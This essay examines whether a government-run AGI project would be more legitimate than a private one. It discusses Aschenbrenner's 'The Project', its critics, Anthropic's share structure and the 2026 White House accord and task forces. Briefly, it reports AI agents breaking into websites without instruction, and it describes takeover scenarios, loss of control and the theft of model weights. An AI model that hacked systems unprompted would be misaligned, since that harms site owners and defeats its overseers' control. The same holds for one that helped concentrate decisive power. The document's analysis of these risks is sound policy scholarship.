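# Would a government-run AGI project be more legitimate than a private one?

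## The question and the terms it needs

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people across nearly all cognitive work. A few private companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are openly trying to build it. Some writers think a national government should build it instead, or take command of the companies' efforts, because a government answers to citizens and a chief executive does not. But even in a democracy, only that country's citizens can vote for its government, and AGI built there would affect people in all other countries.

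Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, predicted in June 2024 that the United States government would end up running an AGI effort, which he called The Project. Others have since argued that a government should run one. The journalist Spencer Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, compares AI to a weapon of mass destruction and objects to leaving it "in the hands of oligarchs". Nationalization means transferring a company's ownership to the state, but a government could also take command through contracts or orders, without owning anything. A government-run project is therefore better defined as an AGI effort whose main decisions a national government makes, whoever owns the equipment or employs the staff. In a private project, a company makes those decisions.

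### Why AGI might bring political power

Most large companies make decisions that affect strangers, yet few people think a car maker needs a mandate from voters. The case for treating AGI differently rests on the kind of power it might give whoever has it. Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, writes that AI systems may come to shape education, health, courts, labor markets, media and national security. Dependence on that scale gives a supplier influence, though banks and electricity companies also have a good deal of influence.

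The larger claim is that AGI could help improve itself. AI research is cognitive work, so a developer with AGI could set many copies of it to work on the next model, which would then be better at the same job. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reports a similar warning from Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, that forthcoming models could automate AI research, improve themselves beyond human capabilities and speed up work on weapons, biology and economics. Such self-improvement might lead to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than AGI. A developer that got there well ahead of everyone else might gain an economic or military advantage that nobody could contest.

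OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, reportedly described such an outcome to his employees in October 2026 as one of three possible endgames for AI. The Information first reported his remarks, citing unnamed sources, in *Altman Describes Three Endgames for AI*, and The News International summarised that report in *Sam Altman outlines 3 AI endgames, including one company dominating all rivals*. In the endgame Altman called "terrible", one company's AI learns to improve itself, and the company gains overwhelming economic power and uses it to "melt everyone else's GPUs", the chips on which AI runs. A state might attempt something similar. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) describes a "US National Project" in which the United States government races to develop advanced AI and establishes unilateral control over AI development worldwide. Barnett and Scher work at the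 Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI.

Any company or state that managed this could set terms for people who had never dealt with it and could not refuse. That is why the comparison with a car maker fails, if the forecast is right. The forecast may be wrong, because it depends on a lead that rivals cannot close and a system that obeys its maker. Barnett and Scher doubt that the system would obey. They regard loss of control, probably ending in human extinction, as the default result of building superintelligence soon. Even on their view, a question of legitimacy arises earlier, at the decision to build, because whoever made that decision would be running the risk on behalf of billions of people who had not agreed to it.

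### What "legitimacy" means

Writers on AI use the word "legitimacy" in at least three ways, often without saying when they switch. In its strict sense, it is a right to make decisions that bind or gravely affect others. Good results do not confer that right. A stranger who gets into your bank account and invests the money well has still acted without authority. Legal power is not enough to establish the right either. Porcaro (2026), in *Could the United States Seize Anthropic at a Discount?*, points out that the federal government may seize almost any private property, including corporate stock, if it pays "just compensation". That rule covers dealings between shareholders and their own government. It does not establish whether the government, having paid them, would have the right to make decisions about AGI for everyone else.

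Accountability is the ability of some group to learn what a decision-maker did, judge it, and correct or remove them. Whether a decision-maker is accountable therefore depends on which group is meant. Critics who call a chief executive unaccountable generally mean that the people who would bear the consequences of his decisions cannot dismiss him, even though a board of directors usually can. A group may also have some of these abilities without the others. For example, an outsider who reads a company's public filings may learn a lot about it and still have no way to correct anything.

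A decision-maker can have the right to decide but lack accountability, or the reverse. For example, an elected government might win a clear mandate to build AGI and then conceal what it did. A company might submit to thorough inspection even though nobody had authorised it to take the risk. A government-run project may therefore do better than a private one by one of these standards but not by the other.

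The remaining sense is public acceptance, which is what Kalash means by a "legitimacy crisis" at the largest AI firms. People worry about jobs, misinformation, surveillance and unelected technology executives, and they are no longer satisfied when companies say "trust us". Kalash suggests that governments take small, non-voting stakes in AI companies and put the returns into a public fund, which might pay for worker retraining or send citizens a dividend, as Alaska does with its oil money. The companies would get "political cover, social legitimacy, and a stronger license to operate".

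Such a scheme might well make AI companies more popular, but it would not give anyone a say in what they build. Voice here means a way to change a decision, as distinct from receiving benefits from it. A citizen who gets a yearly cheque from an AI fund has a benefit but no voice. Kalash recommends this arrangement, because a state with money at stake in a company may become less willing to investigate it. Control would come through general laws, regulators and courts.

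A company can also consider people's interests without giving them a voice. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a type of company under Delaware law whose directors must weigh more than profit. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document that American companies file before selling shares to the public, describes a duty to balance stockholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose and "the best interests of those materially affected by our conduct". For a company that wants to build AGI, those people could include nearly everyone alive. The filing assigns votes to an independent trust, the co-founders, ordinary stockholders and, on a few matters, employees, but not to people who are merely affected.

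The argument over government AGI projects is mainly about accountability and the right to decide. Public acceptance matters in practice, since an arrangement most people detest may not last. But people can accept an arrangement because they know little about it or because it pays them, and neither reason would show that the decision-maker had a right to decide.

### Security, safety and competence

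Many arguments for state control are not about legitimacy. Adam Thierer, who opposes such control, writes in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that its advocates always invoke the same aims: "safety, security, job protection, wealth-sharing, etc." These are predictions about results. A government might guard an AI model from foreign spies better than a company does, or it might be slower and clumsier at the engineering. Evidence could show either, but neither would establish who had the right to decide. Ackerman's sentence that AI is too dangerous to leave to oligarchs combines a claim about safety with a claim about who should rule.

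Barnett and Scher make the same sort of comparison in more detail, rating a US National Project against a "Light-Touch" world, much like the present one, in which private companies develop AI under limited regulation. They rate the risk of misuse by terrorists and other malicious actors as low for the national project and high for the private path. They rate the risks of war and of a bad regime becoming permanent as high for the national project and medium for the private path. Loss of control is a high risk for both. These ratings are the two researchers' own judgements, and they prefer a worldwide halt to either option. Even if every rating is correct, a reader would learn only which path is more dangerous and in what way, not whether the US government or a private company has the right to choose that path for people in other countries.

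One way to isolate the question of legitimacy is to imagine a government-run project and a private one that are equally safe, secure and competent, and ask whether there is still a reason to prefer one. Any such reason concerns legitimacy. This doesn't completely separate legitimacy from competence, because a government needs some competence to be accountable. If it cannot stop thieves from copying its AI, it cannot keep its promises to voters about how people will use it.

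### Who commands, and how many projects

People just as often confuse two other questions: who commands an AGI project and how many projects there should be. "Nationalize the labs" usually suggests a single project under a single government, but the two questions are independent. A government could direct four companies and keep them in competition, or four companies could merge under a private board with no government in charge.

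Altman's endgames differ in the number of projects and in who commands them. The "terrible" one has a single project under private command. The one he reportedly favours keeps several private developers and adds an international inspectorate that would audit models before release. It would be modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. The last is inspired by CERN, the particle physics laboratory that European states fund jointly. The main AI labs would merge, or channel their research through one international consortium, which would supply models to the participating nations. As The News International reports it, this plan has a single project but does not specify whether the consortium would answer to governments, to the companies that formed it, or to some mixture of the two.

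The distinction matters because each complaint about the present situation concerns only one of the questions. If the problem is that companies cut corners to beat one another, fewer projects would help, and a private merger might work as well as a government takeover. But a merger would make things worse if the problem is that nobody elected the people in charge, since one unelected executive would replace several. The number of projects also depends on whether one counts within a country or worldwide. A United States project that absorbed every American lab would be the only one in the country, but one of several in the world as long as China kept its own developers going.

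### What "private" covers

The term "private" also covers very different companies. In a closely held firm, a few founders and investors own the shares, and outsiders learn little beyond what the firm chooses to publish. A listed firm sells shares on a stock exchange and must disclose its finances, risks and governance rules. A heavily regulated firm, whether listed or not, makes its own decisions within limits that public officials set and enforce.

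In November 2026, Anthropic became the first developer of frontier AI, the most capable models of the day, to go from closely held to publicly listed. The company and its co-founders raised $107.3 billion, according to Mascarenhas and Lipschultz in *Anthropic IPO raises $107.3 billion, surpassing SpaceX's record debut*, and buyers in London and Tokyo competed with Wall Street for the shares. The listing made the company more answerable to its tens of thousands of new owners in many countries, since they and everyone else can now read about its inner workings, but it changed very little about who controls the company. The seven co-founders hold a special share that carries 50.1 percent of the votes on general stockholder matters, so all the other stockholders together could not outvote them. The independent trust elects a majority of the board. Nasdaq's rules exempt a company under this kind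 of control from having an independent nominating committee, and KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Anthropic has used the exemption to seat its president, Daniela Amodei, the chief executive's sister, on that committee.

Anthropic defends the design as protection for its mission against investor pressure, and stockholders with full control might care more about profit than about anyone's safety. Either way, a listing can add information without adding much power to correct or remove anyone. If a company had one vote per share and no founders' block, foreigners could buy real votes in it, though only in proportion to their money.

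The comparison also depends on how far the private firm is regulated. A democratic government is clearly more accountable than a closely held firm with no regulator, at least to its own citizens. If the law already covers a firm's safety tests, releases and incident reports, the government would gain less by taking command, because elected officials would already control part of what matters. The dispute would narrow to the decisions that regulation leaves to the company, such as what to build next and how fast.

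In late 2026 the American companies were some way short of that. Several had signed a White House accord on safety principles, but it was voluntary. President Trump then created a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, and gave it 120 days to recommend how to oversee the technology. Clayton said that Americans want to know "the government is the cop on the beat" (MeriTalk, *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’*, 2026). Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* reports that the group had yet to examine whether the law should require AI companies to report security breaches, and that Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, objected that the initiative lacked a durable strategy authorized by Congress. Her objection also concerns legitimacy, in this case the government's. Trump said that the Force would reach out to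 consumers, public interest groups and religious organizations (Fortune, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*, 2026). That consultation gives them a voice only if it can change the recommendations.

None of this put the government in command. When the Justice Department added its own task force in November, Attorney General Todd Blanche said that development "will continue to be powered by American innovators", according to Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026). The names of these bodies can mislead because Trump has ordered the executive branch to say "super intelligence" for AI of every kind, while researchers use "superintelligence" only for systems far beyond human ability.

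### Timeline

- **June 2024:** Aschenbrenner predicts a United States government AGI effort, The Project.
- **May 2025:** Barnett and Scher analyse a US National Project and advise against it.
- **July 2026:** Kalash cites reported talks about a 5 percent government stake in OpenAI.
- **Late September 2026:** Leading AI companies sign the voluntary White House accord.
- **4 October 2026:** Trump sets up the Super Intelligence Force.
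- **26 October 2026:** Anthropic files publicly to sell its shares.
- **5 November 2026:** The Justice Department announces its Super Intelligence Task Force.
- **November 2026:** Anthropic completes its share sale, while OpenAI plans no listing before 2027.

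## The 2024 case for a United States government project

Aschenbrenner made his case in *The Project*, a chapter of his June 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*. The chapter's title recalls the Manhattan Project, the secret American programme that built the first atomic bombs. People in Silicon Valley had talked for years about a similar project to build superintelligence, but the idea "hit the mainstream" with this essay, according to *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a report on how to set up and secure such an effort.

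Most of the chapter is about spies, safety and war. The argument about who should be in charge takes up only a few paragraphs, under the heading "A sane chain of command for superintelligence". Aschenbrenner does not number its steps, but they come to this:

1. Superintelligence would be a decisive military power, and at first the most powerful weapon in existence.
2. Democratic societies put power of that kind under an elected government.
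3. A chief executive or a nonprofit board that held it instead could overthrow the state.
4. The institutions that restrain government have survived centuries of testing, whereas the special governance structures of AI companies collapsed at their first test.
5. Therefore the government must command superintelligence.

The argument depends heavily on the military claim in premise 1. Another chapter, *The Free World Must Prevail*, predicts that superintelligence will bring a decisive economic and military advantage. In *The Project*, Aschenbrenner expects the whole American arsenal to be obsolete, probably by the early 2030s. He expects AI to invent new weapons, such as stealthy drone swarms that could destroy a country's nuclear forces in a surprise attack. He also expects it to break into computer systems that no human hacker could.

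Only premise 2 directly concerns the right to decide. Aschenbrenner treats it as settled practice, writing that "we've decided democratic governments should control the military". He argues in a footnote that once the government has the biggest guns, people settle their disagreements in court instead of fighting. That is a good reason for some public authority to hold the most powerful weapons within a country. But "we" means the citizens of a democracy, and a decision by Americans about who commands their own army does not obviously extend to a technology that he expects to remake the world order.

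The fear of a coup in premise 3 rests on automation. Aschenbrenner thinks a chief executive with superintelligence could plausibly seize power without help from the company's staff, because AI would by then be doing most of their work. The same reasoning applies to a president. Aschenbrenner lists generals who refuse to follow illegal orders among the checks on government, but a president who could give those orders to obedient AI systems would not need the generals. Automation would therefore weaken one of the safeguards Aschenbrenner relies on against a government coup.

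Aschenbrenner calls premise 4 "Burkean", after Edmund Burke, the eighteenth-century politician and writer who trusted inherited institutions more than new designs. The failed test is OpenAI's board crisis of November 2023. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* (2026), a blog post that checks his claims against events, recounts that the board dismissed Sam Altman, about 700 employees threatened to resign, and within five days Altman was back and the board had new members. The episode is good evidence that a board's legal power to dismiss an executive may have little effect when the staff side with the executive. But it is one episode at one company, and Aschenbrenner compares it with an entire constitutional order.

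*Aschenbrenner's Receipts* also argues that Burke could be used against The Project. Burke warned that radical changes to institutions tend to do unintended damage, even when the reformers mean well. The Project would be such a change, because it would merge the leading AI companies and move their researchers to a secure site within a few years. A Burkean might prefer stronger governance inside the companies, slower state involvement and several firms working in parallel. Aschenbrenner could answer that slow reform is no use if superintelligence arrives within the decade. Even so, The Project would be a new organisation with no record of its own, and the long record of Congress, the courts and the armed forces counts in its favour only if those bodies really control it.

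Aschenbrenner's premises are also not enough to establish his conclusion. If no chief executive should command a decisive weapon, the government could take command of it, but legislators could also forbid anyone to build it or regulate the companies so tightly that no executive could act freely. Aschenbrenner rejects regulation because he expects the critical period to resemble a war, with the situation changing every week. He may be right, but that is a judgement about speed and competence. Without it, his premises support only the weaker conclusion that no private person should have sole command of superintelligence.

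### Spies, safety and China

Aschenbrenner writes that security alone is enough to require a government project, even without the argument about command. The danger is that Chinese spies will steal a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI system. Anyone who copies the weights has the system too. He doubts that any private company could keep the spies out. Defending the weights would take help from the intelligence services, extreme vetting and constant monitoring of researchers, and physical protection of the data centres. If a company did learn to guard its models perfectly, that would answer the argument from espionage but not the worry about its chief executive.

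The same goes for most of what he writes about safety. He argues that commercial competition could push every company to rush when it might be wiser to "spend some of our lead" on solving safety problems. He imagines a week in which the safety measurements on a new system look ambiguous and somebody proposes a three-month delay, just as intelligence reports arrive that China has stolen the weights and is racing ahead. He wants a serious chain of command to decide whether to delay. He also admits that he is "not confident" a government project would be competent.

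One sentence in the safety passage touches on legitimacy. Aschenbrenner doubts that anyone can trust the companies' promises enough "to stake the lives of every American" on them. Whoever builds a dangerous system risks other people's lives, and it matters whether those people gave permission. But he immediately turns to the companies' lack of competence and seriousness, and he mentions only American lives.

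Many people would rather see a democracy than a dictatorship get superintelligence first. That is a reason to want the United States to beat China, but it does not settle whether the government or a company should run the American project. An American company that got there first would satisfy the preference just as well, so the argument favors a government project only if a company would be more likely to lose the race or have its work stolen, which are questions of competence and security.

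### What he concedes

Aschenbrenner qualifies his position in several ways that critics often miss. He twice calls his main claim descriptive, meaning that he is predicting that the government will take over. But he also makes many recommendations in the chapter, and it is fair to assess them as such. He writes that superintelligence "should not be under the unilateral command of a random CEO" and that The Project is "the only sane" option.

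He does not expect the government to buy the companies outright, though he thinks it might. The government could work with them as the Defense Department works with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, he thinks, or it might form a joint venture with cloud providers and AI companies. The companies would merge "voluntarily" (his quotation marks). *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) describes one legal route to a similar result. Under the Defense Production Act, the president can compel companies to accept contracts for national defence and can control the distribution of essential materials and facilities. A government that used the Act to monopolise computing power might in effect ban everyone else from training frontier models, without owning any AI companies. That would still be a government-run project by the definition used here.

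He adds that government is needed "regardless of the Administration". This is consistent with his view that authority belongs to the office and its surrounding institutions. A citizen can think a president reckless and still accept that he commands the army. But the argument then depends heavily on those institutions, which have to restrain the worst president the country might elect.

Aschenbrenner seems to recognise this, and thinks Congress would have to take part, both to pay for The Project and to check it. In a footnote, he recalls that Congress and even the vice president did not know about the Manhattan Project, and suggests that the Senate should confirm key officials this time. Confirmation would give elected senators a say over who runs The Project, but would not by itself let them find out what those officials did afterwards or stop them. He leaves the rest of the design open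 and complains that hardly anyone has worked on it.

He also expects the state's dominance to be temporary. Once the initial danger has passed, companies would go back to developing civilian uses, as Boeing did when it turned its bomber technology into airliners, while the government would keep control of military uses. He proposes forming an alliance of democracies and offering to share peaceful benefits with other countries.

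### The nuclear comparison

Aschenbrenner supports the argument about command with a nuclear comparison, asking readers to imagine Elon Musk with final command of America's nuclear weapons. Few people would want that, but the existing arrangement is not very reassuring either. Rebecca Gibbons explains in *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (2026) that the president alone decides whether to launch. An aide follows the president everywhere with a case known as the "football". Members of Congress have proposed limits on the president's power to use nuclear weapons first. Polls find that most Americans are uncomfortable with one person having sole authority to launch, and some other nuclear states require more than one person to decide.

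Gibbons finds the comparison useful to the extent that it shows the danger of giving single individuals so much responsibility. She applies that to company heads such as Altman and Anthropic's Dario Amodei as well as to presidents. Presidents still differ in an important way, because voters choose them and can replace them at the next election. But elections are years apart, and a nuclear launch takes minutes. If decisions about superintelligence come as fast as Aschenbrenner expects, elections will be too slow to control each one, and much will depend on who else has to agree to an order.

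The comparison also fits some AI decisions better than others. A nuclear weapon does its damage when someone in authority launches it, but Gibbons notes that much of the harm from AI would come later, when members of the public misuse a model that a company has released. A strict chain of command could govern what the state does with its own AI and keep a dangerous model secret. It would help less in deciding which models ordinary people should be able to use, which is closer to a question of regulation.

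Aschenbrenner points out another difference in a footnote. Private companies make components for nuclear weapons, but the government never lets them possess a finished one. By that standard, he admits, his version of The Project would be "unprecedentedly privatized". This is a bigger problem for him than the footnote suggests. The government can take over a bomb at the stage when separate parts become a weapon, but an AI model has no equivalent stage. Under a Boeing-style contract, the contractor that trained the model would have the complete system, the equivalent of a finished weapon, as soon as training ended, and probably a capable version well before that.

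The government could avoid this by controlling the data centre and the researchers throughout training. Aschenbrenner proposes a secure site with heavy monitoring, but that would give the government far more control than the Pentagon usually has over an aircraft maker. The more The Project resembles ordinary contracting, the more it preserves the private command he set out to remove. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* also notes that bombs need uranium or plutonium, which states could control, whereas anyone who steals a model's weights can copy them without limit.

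A reader's comment under *On Dwarksh's Podcast with Leopold Aschenbrenner*, a commentary on the interview, raises a deeper objection. The commenter argues that a superintelligence that obeyed its owner could be used to build the society its owner wants, while nuclear weapons can destroy a society but not build one. A president with a nuclear arsenal still needs soldiers, officials and taxpayers to get anything done, and needing their cooperation is a large part of what restrains him. Aschenbrenner is right that the American military could already seize power and has not done so, but that record is evidence of how the old checks work on rulers who depend on other people, and much weaker evidence of how they would work on a ruler who does not.

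### A weapon or a general-purpose input

The writer Maxwell Tabarrok replied to the essay a month after it appeared. He agrees that investment will grow enormously, that this will be enough to produce AGI, and that AGI will be essential to military competition, but he denies that a government takeover follows. Electricity also spread fast, gave great power to those who had it, and became essential to every army, yet there was never a Manhattan Project for it. Private firms developed most of it, and the government became one customer among many. Much the same happened with steel, explosives, computing and the internet.

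Tabarrok argues that a state can usually protect its military advantage by guarding the last few steps of production and leaving the earlier ones open. A foreign power that has the electricity and jet engines needed for a B-2 bomber still cannot build one without the blueprints and the specialised engineers. Nuclear weapons are unusual because the state oversees so much of the supply chain and is the only buyer.

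Tabarrok thinks that whether AGI is more like a bomb or more like electricity depends on how much someone has to add to a model before it is militarily useful. His evidence comes from Aschenbrenner's own essay. On SWE-Bench, a test built from real programming problems, GPT-4 solved about 2 percent by itself and 14 to 23 percent with the scaffolding (the software and tools around a model) of a product called Devin. If models need that much scaffolding, the armed forces could buy general AI from private suppliers and keep their own tools, data and plans secret, as they already do with other technology.

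This attacks premise 1. Tabarrok disputes that a trained model is itself a weapon, which the rest of the argument depends on, though he does not dispute that AGI matters for war. Democracies put missiles under military command, but not power stations or steelworks, even though no army could fight without them. If AGI is an input of that sort, the rule that elected governments control weapons does not cover it. There is also less reason to fear a coup, because the head of an electricity company cannot take over the country by owning generators.

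His classification has some historical support. In a paper on international security, OpenAI observes that general-purpose technologies and long-run economic shifts have often affected the balance of power more than particular weapons have. But this also shows that an input may have larger consequences than a weapon. Governments regulated electricity companies, and sometimes owned them, for reasons that had little to do with weapons. Tabarrok's reply therefore removes one argument for state command but doesn't show that AGI should be left to the market.

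The reply is also out of date, since the SWE-Bench scores describe models of 2024. By 2026 companies were running AI agents that could do harm without anyone telling them to, and the head of Trump's Super Intelligence Force was discussing cases of agents breaking into websites. Those agents still used scaffolding, but it was easy to obtain, which is a problem for the theory that scaffolding is the part worth guarding. The comparison with electricity is weakest for superintelligence, since a system far more capable than any human engineer could presumably build its own tools.

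Frontier models also differ from electricity in that they are very expensive to train but cost almost nothing to copy, so a government might want to secure them against theft even if they are only an input. This restores much of Aschenbrenner's argument from espionage, but it doesn't support his claim about who has the right to command.

### The forecast and what happened

Aschenbrenner attached dates to his story, so it is possible to check how far events have followed it.

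| Prediction of June 2024 | His date | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI beats people with PhDs at raw problem-solving | 2025/26 | Largely correct on written tests |
| AI earns big technology companies over $100 billion a year | 2025/26 | Behind in March, at $60 billion |
| Washington turns sombre and asks whether it needs an AGI Manhattan Project | 2026/27 | Alarm is widespread, but officials mostly discuss oversight |
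| The companies merge, Congress spends trillions and the core researchers move to a secure site | Late 2026 to 2028 | None of this has happened |

The technical forecasts did well. When Aschenbrenner wrote, the best score on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions, was about 60 percent, and he expected models to master it within a generation or two. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* records a score of 94.3 percent by May 2026. In March 2026, another scorecard, *How did Leopold do?*, found that investment in data centres was ahead of his predictions and the government's response was behind them. Its verdicts deserve some caution because Anthropic's model Claude did most of the analysis.

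The same scorecard put the highest AI revenue at $60 billion a year. In its interpretation, Aschenbrenner predicted $100 billion by the middle of 2026, so in March revenue was short of his forecast with a few months left.

The political forecasts did much worse. Officials did borrow the language of the Manhattan Project. Gibbons notes that the energy secretary, Chris Wright, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" in February 2025, and a commission that advises Congress had already recommended a programme of that kind. An executive order of November 2025, the Genesis Mission, used similar words to put national laboratories to work on AI for science. According to *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, however, the administration had not used the Defense Production Act for an AGI project by May 2026. It had also loosened controls on chip exports, which Aschenbrenner expected to tighten. In December 2025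 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell some advanced chips to China in return for a quarter of the revenue, which a government would be unlikely to allow if it thought it was months from a decisive weapon.

Some of the shocks he expected to change minds have arrived in a milder form. He predicted "terrifying demonstrations", perhaps an AI that hacked critical systems by itself, and the discovery that Chinese spies had infiltrated the companies. In 2026 AI agents compromised websites, and MeriTalk reports that agents from Anthropic also submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the State Department during testing. The FBI also charged an OpenAI employee, a Saudi national, with hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. Jay Clayton, who leads the Super Intelligence Force, cited the case as a warning about espionage but did not call it state-sponsored, according to Asianet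 Newsable's *Corporate, State Espionage Are ‘Realities’ Of The AI Race*.

Washington responded to all this by supervising the companies. National security officials are involved. Clayton is the director of national intelligence, and Hindustan Times lists a senior Pentagon official among his deputies and the defense secretary among the Force's members. But the Force's committees deal with incident reporting, the protection of critical infrastructure, and law enforcement. Clayton said of AI that hacks websites, "If your product does that, you are responsible," which is how a regulator talks to a company that makes its own decisions. Some of the most alarmed members of Congress want a different response. Common Dreams quotes Representative Yassamin Ansari calling for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence.

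Aschenbrenner predicted that The Project would start by 2028, so it is too early to call his forecast wrong. He points out that Washington was also slow to start the atomic bomb programme, but then moved very quickly.

### From "inevitable" to "legitimate"

If the government does take over AGI development in 2027, Aschenbrenner will have predicted it correctly, but that would not show that the government had a right to do it. In the same chapter, he says it is plausible that a chief executive with superintelligence could overthrow the United States government. Even if everyone came to expect this, nobody would conclude that the executive had a right to rule. The same reasoning applies to a confident forecast of a government takeover, because both predictions are about who will have power.

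Aschenbrenner does not really claim that a government project would be good because it is inevitable. One of his headings reads "The Project is inevitable; whether it's good is not". But readers can easily conclude from its inevitability that it would be good, especially when a chapter alternates between what Washington will do and what "we will need".

If a state takeover is certain, there is little point in asking whether a private project would be more legitimate, since no private project could last long. It makes more sense to ask what kind of government project would be acceptable and how soon to start designing it. Aschenbrenner draws this lesson when he argues that an early takeover would be less chaotic than a late one. But that reasoning holds only if a takeover is nearly certain. So far the government has chosen oversight, and while that remains possible, the comparison between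 public and private command still matters.

Forecasts of this kind can also help to bring about what they predict. *Against Aschenbrenner* calls his story "performative" rather than descriptive. It argues that treating AI as a matter of national survival encourages extraordinary measures and military rivalry, which make the dangerous world he describes more likely. The influence of Aschenbrenner's essay is hard to measure. It plainly spread the idea of a Manhattan Project for AI, but the administration then sold chips to China, which it would hardly have done if it were following his plan. Still, if officials might act on a forecast, its author is in much the same position as someone who recommends the policy. Ackerman openly calls for nationalization rather than claiming merely to predict it. Aschenbrenner's prediction needs the same kind of defence as a recommendation if anyone uses it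 to justify a takeover, and his chapter's defence rests mainly on the claim that elected governments should control decisive weapons.

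## Ways a government can take control, and who then answers to whom

If elected governments should control decisive weapons, as Aschenbrenner argues, it matters what kind of control they have. A government can ask AI companies for promises, take shares in them, order them to do particular work, hire them as a single merged contractor, or own them. The table lists these roughly from weakest to strongest, as they would work in the United States. Nobody has tried a merged contractor or direct ownership for AGI, so those two rows are inferences from how American government usually works.

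| Form of control | Who makes the main decisions | Who can overrule them | Who can remove them | What the public can see |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary accord | Company executives | Company boards | Boards and controlling shareholders | What the companies choose to publish or must already disclose |
| 5 percent stake without votes | Company executives | Company boards | Boards and controlling shareholders | The same, plus the value of the stake |
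| 50 percent stake with votes and board seats | Company executives, under a board with some public directors | The board, including the public directors | The board, if the public directors have enough allies | Company filings and the public fund's reports |
| Compulsory orders | The president for the work ordered, executives for the rest | Courts, or Congress by changing the law | Voters remove the president, boards remove executives | Often little, unless the company sues |
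| Merged consortium under contract | A government agency for goals, the consortium for methods | The president, or Congress through the budget | The agency can replace the contractor, if another exists | Whatever the agency does not classify |
| Direct ownership | Officials whom the president appoints | The president, Congress and the courts | The president removes officials, voters remove the president | Whatever the government releases |

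The government's legal power grows from one row to the next, but a president's real influence may not, because threatening a company's contracts can influence it more than owning a small block of its shares.

### Promises to the White House

On 29 September 2026, Trump and senior executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers of control. Each company is to monitor its own models for dangerous capabilities and unintended hacking. An internal team and then an outside auditor check that the monitoring works, and a committee of independent directors oversees the results.

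The government has no part in the audits. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord provides for neither a government-appointed auditor nor a common testing method. The auditors report to the company's directors. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the four commitments, and none requires anyone to publish findings. Trump told reporters that the accord was morally binding and that AI companies should police themselves. Ignoring the accord would not be illegal, though it might anger him.

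People can at least read the accord, because Trump posted it online. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that in August the White House had met the leading companies and drawn up a voluntary framework for frontier models, but kept the text private. Outsiders therefore cannot hold either the companies or officials to that framework.

Five days after the accord, Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, which Jay Clayton leads with the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the federal personnel office. They report to the president and his chief of staff. The Force does not command an AI project, and Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* says it will not function as a research laboratory. Under its charter, it is to recommend how the government can respond better to AI incidents with the powers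 it already has, according to Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI*. Such recommendations would not need a vote in Congress. If the Force does lead to more control over the companies, the president could be the one who gains it.

### Shares in the companies

In June 2026, Trump suggested that the government take stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, which would make the taxpayer "essentially a partner", according to a Daily Maverick column by Steven Boykey Sidley. *'It would make 'em rich'* (Hale, 2026) reports that Trump wanted the stakes to make the American people rich. In July, *OpenAI could reportedly give 5% stake to US government* (Deutscher, 2026) covered reports that OpenAI might hand over 5 percent of its shares.

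Sidley puts the combined value of OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX, which owns xAI, at almost $4 trillion. Five percent of that is about $200 billion, or a little under $600 for each American. That is the value of the shares, and a yearly payment from them would be much smaller. The shares also would not let anybody change what the companies do. An owner of 5 percent of the votes cannot dismiss a chief executive or delay a model's release, and an owner of non-voting shares cannot vote at all.

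Sidley offers a better reason than enrichment. Taxpayers funded much of the research behind AI and will bear many of the social costs, so he asks why the public should own none of the result. This is a good argument for a share of the profits. It might also support a demand for votes, since early investors in a company often get both. But those votes would be a return on an investment, so someone whose country had paid for none of the research would have no claim to them, however much AGI affected her.

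Senator Bernie Sanders wants far more than 5 percent. According to Sidley, his bill would make certain companies pay a one-time tax of 50 percent in stock. A public fund would hold and vote the stock, take seats on the companies' boards and pay dividends to citizens, which could give the public control as well as money.

How much control the fund gave would depend on who cast its votes and on the companies' own voting rules. If the president appoints that person, the president gains most of the power. Independent trustees would be harder for a president to direct, but voters would also find it harder to correct them. At Anthropic, a fund that owned half of the ordinary stock would have only about a quarter of the votes on general matters, unless the law also overrode the co-founders' special share.

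A 50 percent stake would also give the government a large financial interest in companies it regulates. To limit that conflict, Kalash proposes putting any shares in a separate fund, keeping them away from ministries that regulate or buy AI, and capping or suspending their voting rights. This might well protect regulators from temptation, but it would also remove the control that Sanders wants.

### What a president can get without Congress

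The federal government is already a large shareholder in private companies. CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses* uses a count from the Cato Institute, a think tank that favours free markets. Mint's *See the Trump administration stock portfolio that spans more than 40 companies* counts deals rather than companies and finds 43, worth around $30 billion. Analysts told Mint that the legal authority for many of the deals is untested.

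The US government has bought stakes in companies before, but usually during a war or a crisis and with lawmakers' approval. Congress authorised the 2008 programme that shored up hundreds of banks, for example. Tad DeHaven, the Cato analyst who spoke to CBS News, says the current administration has built its portfolio "unofficially, without legislation".

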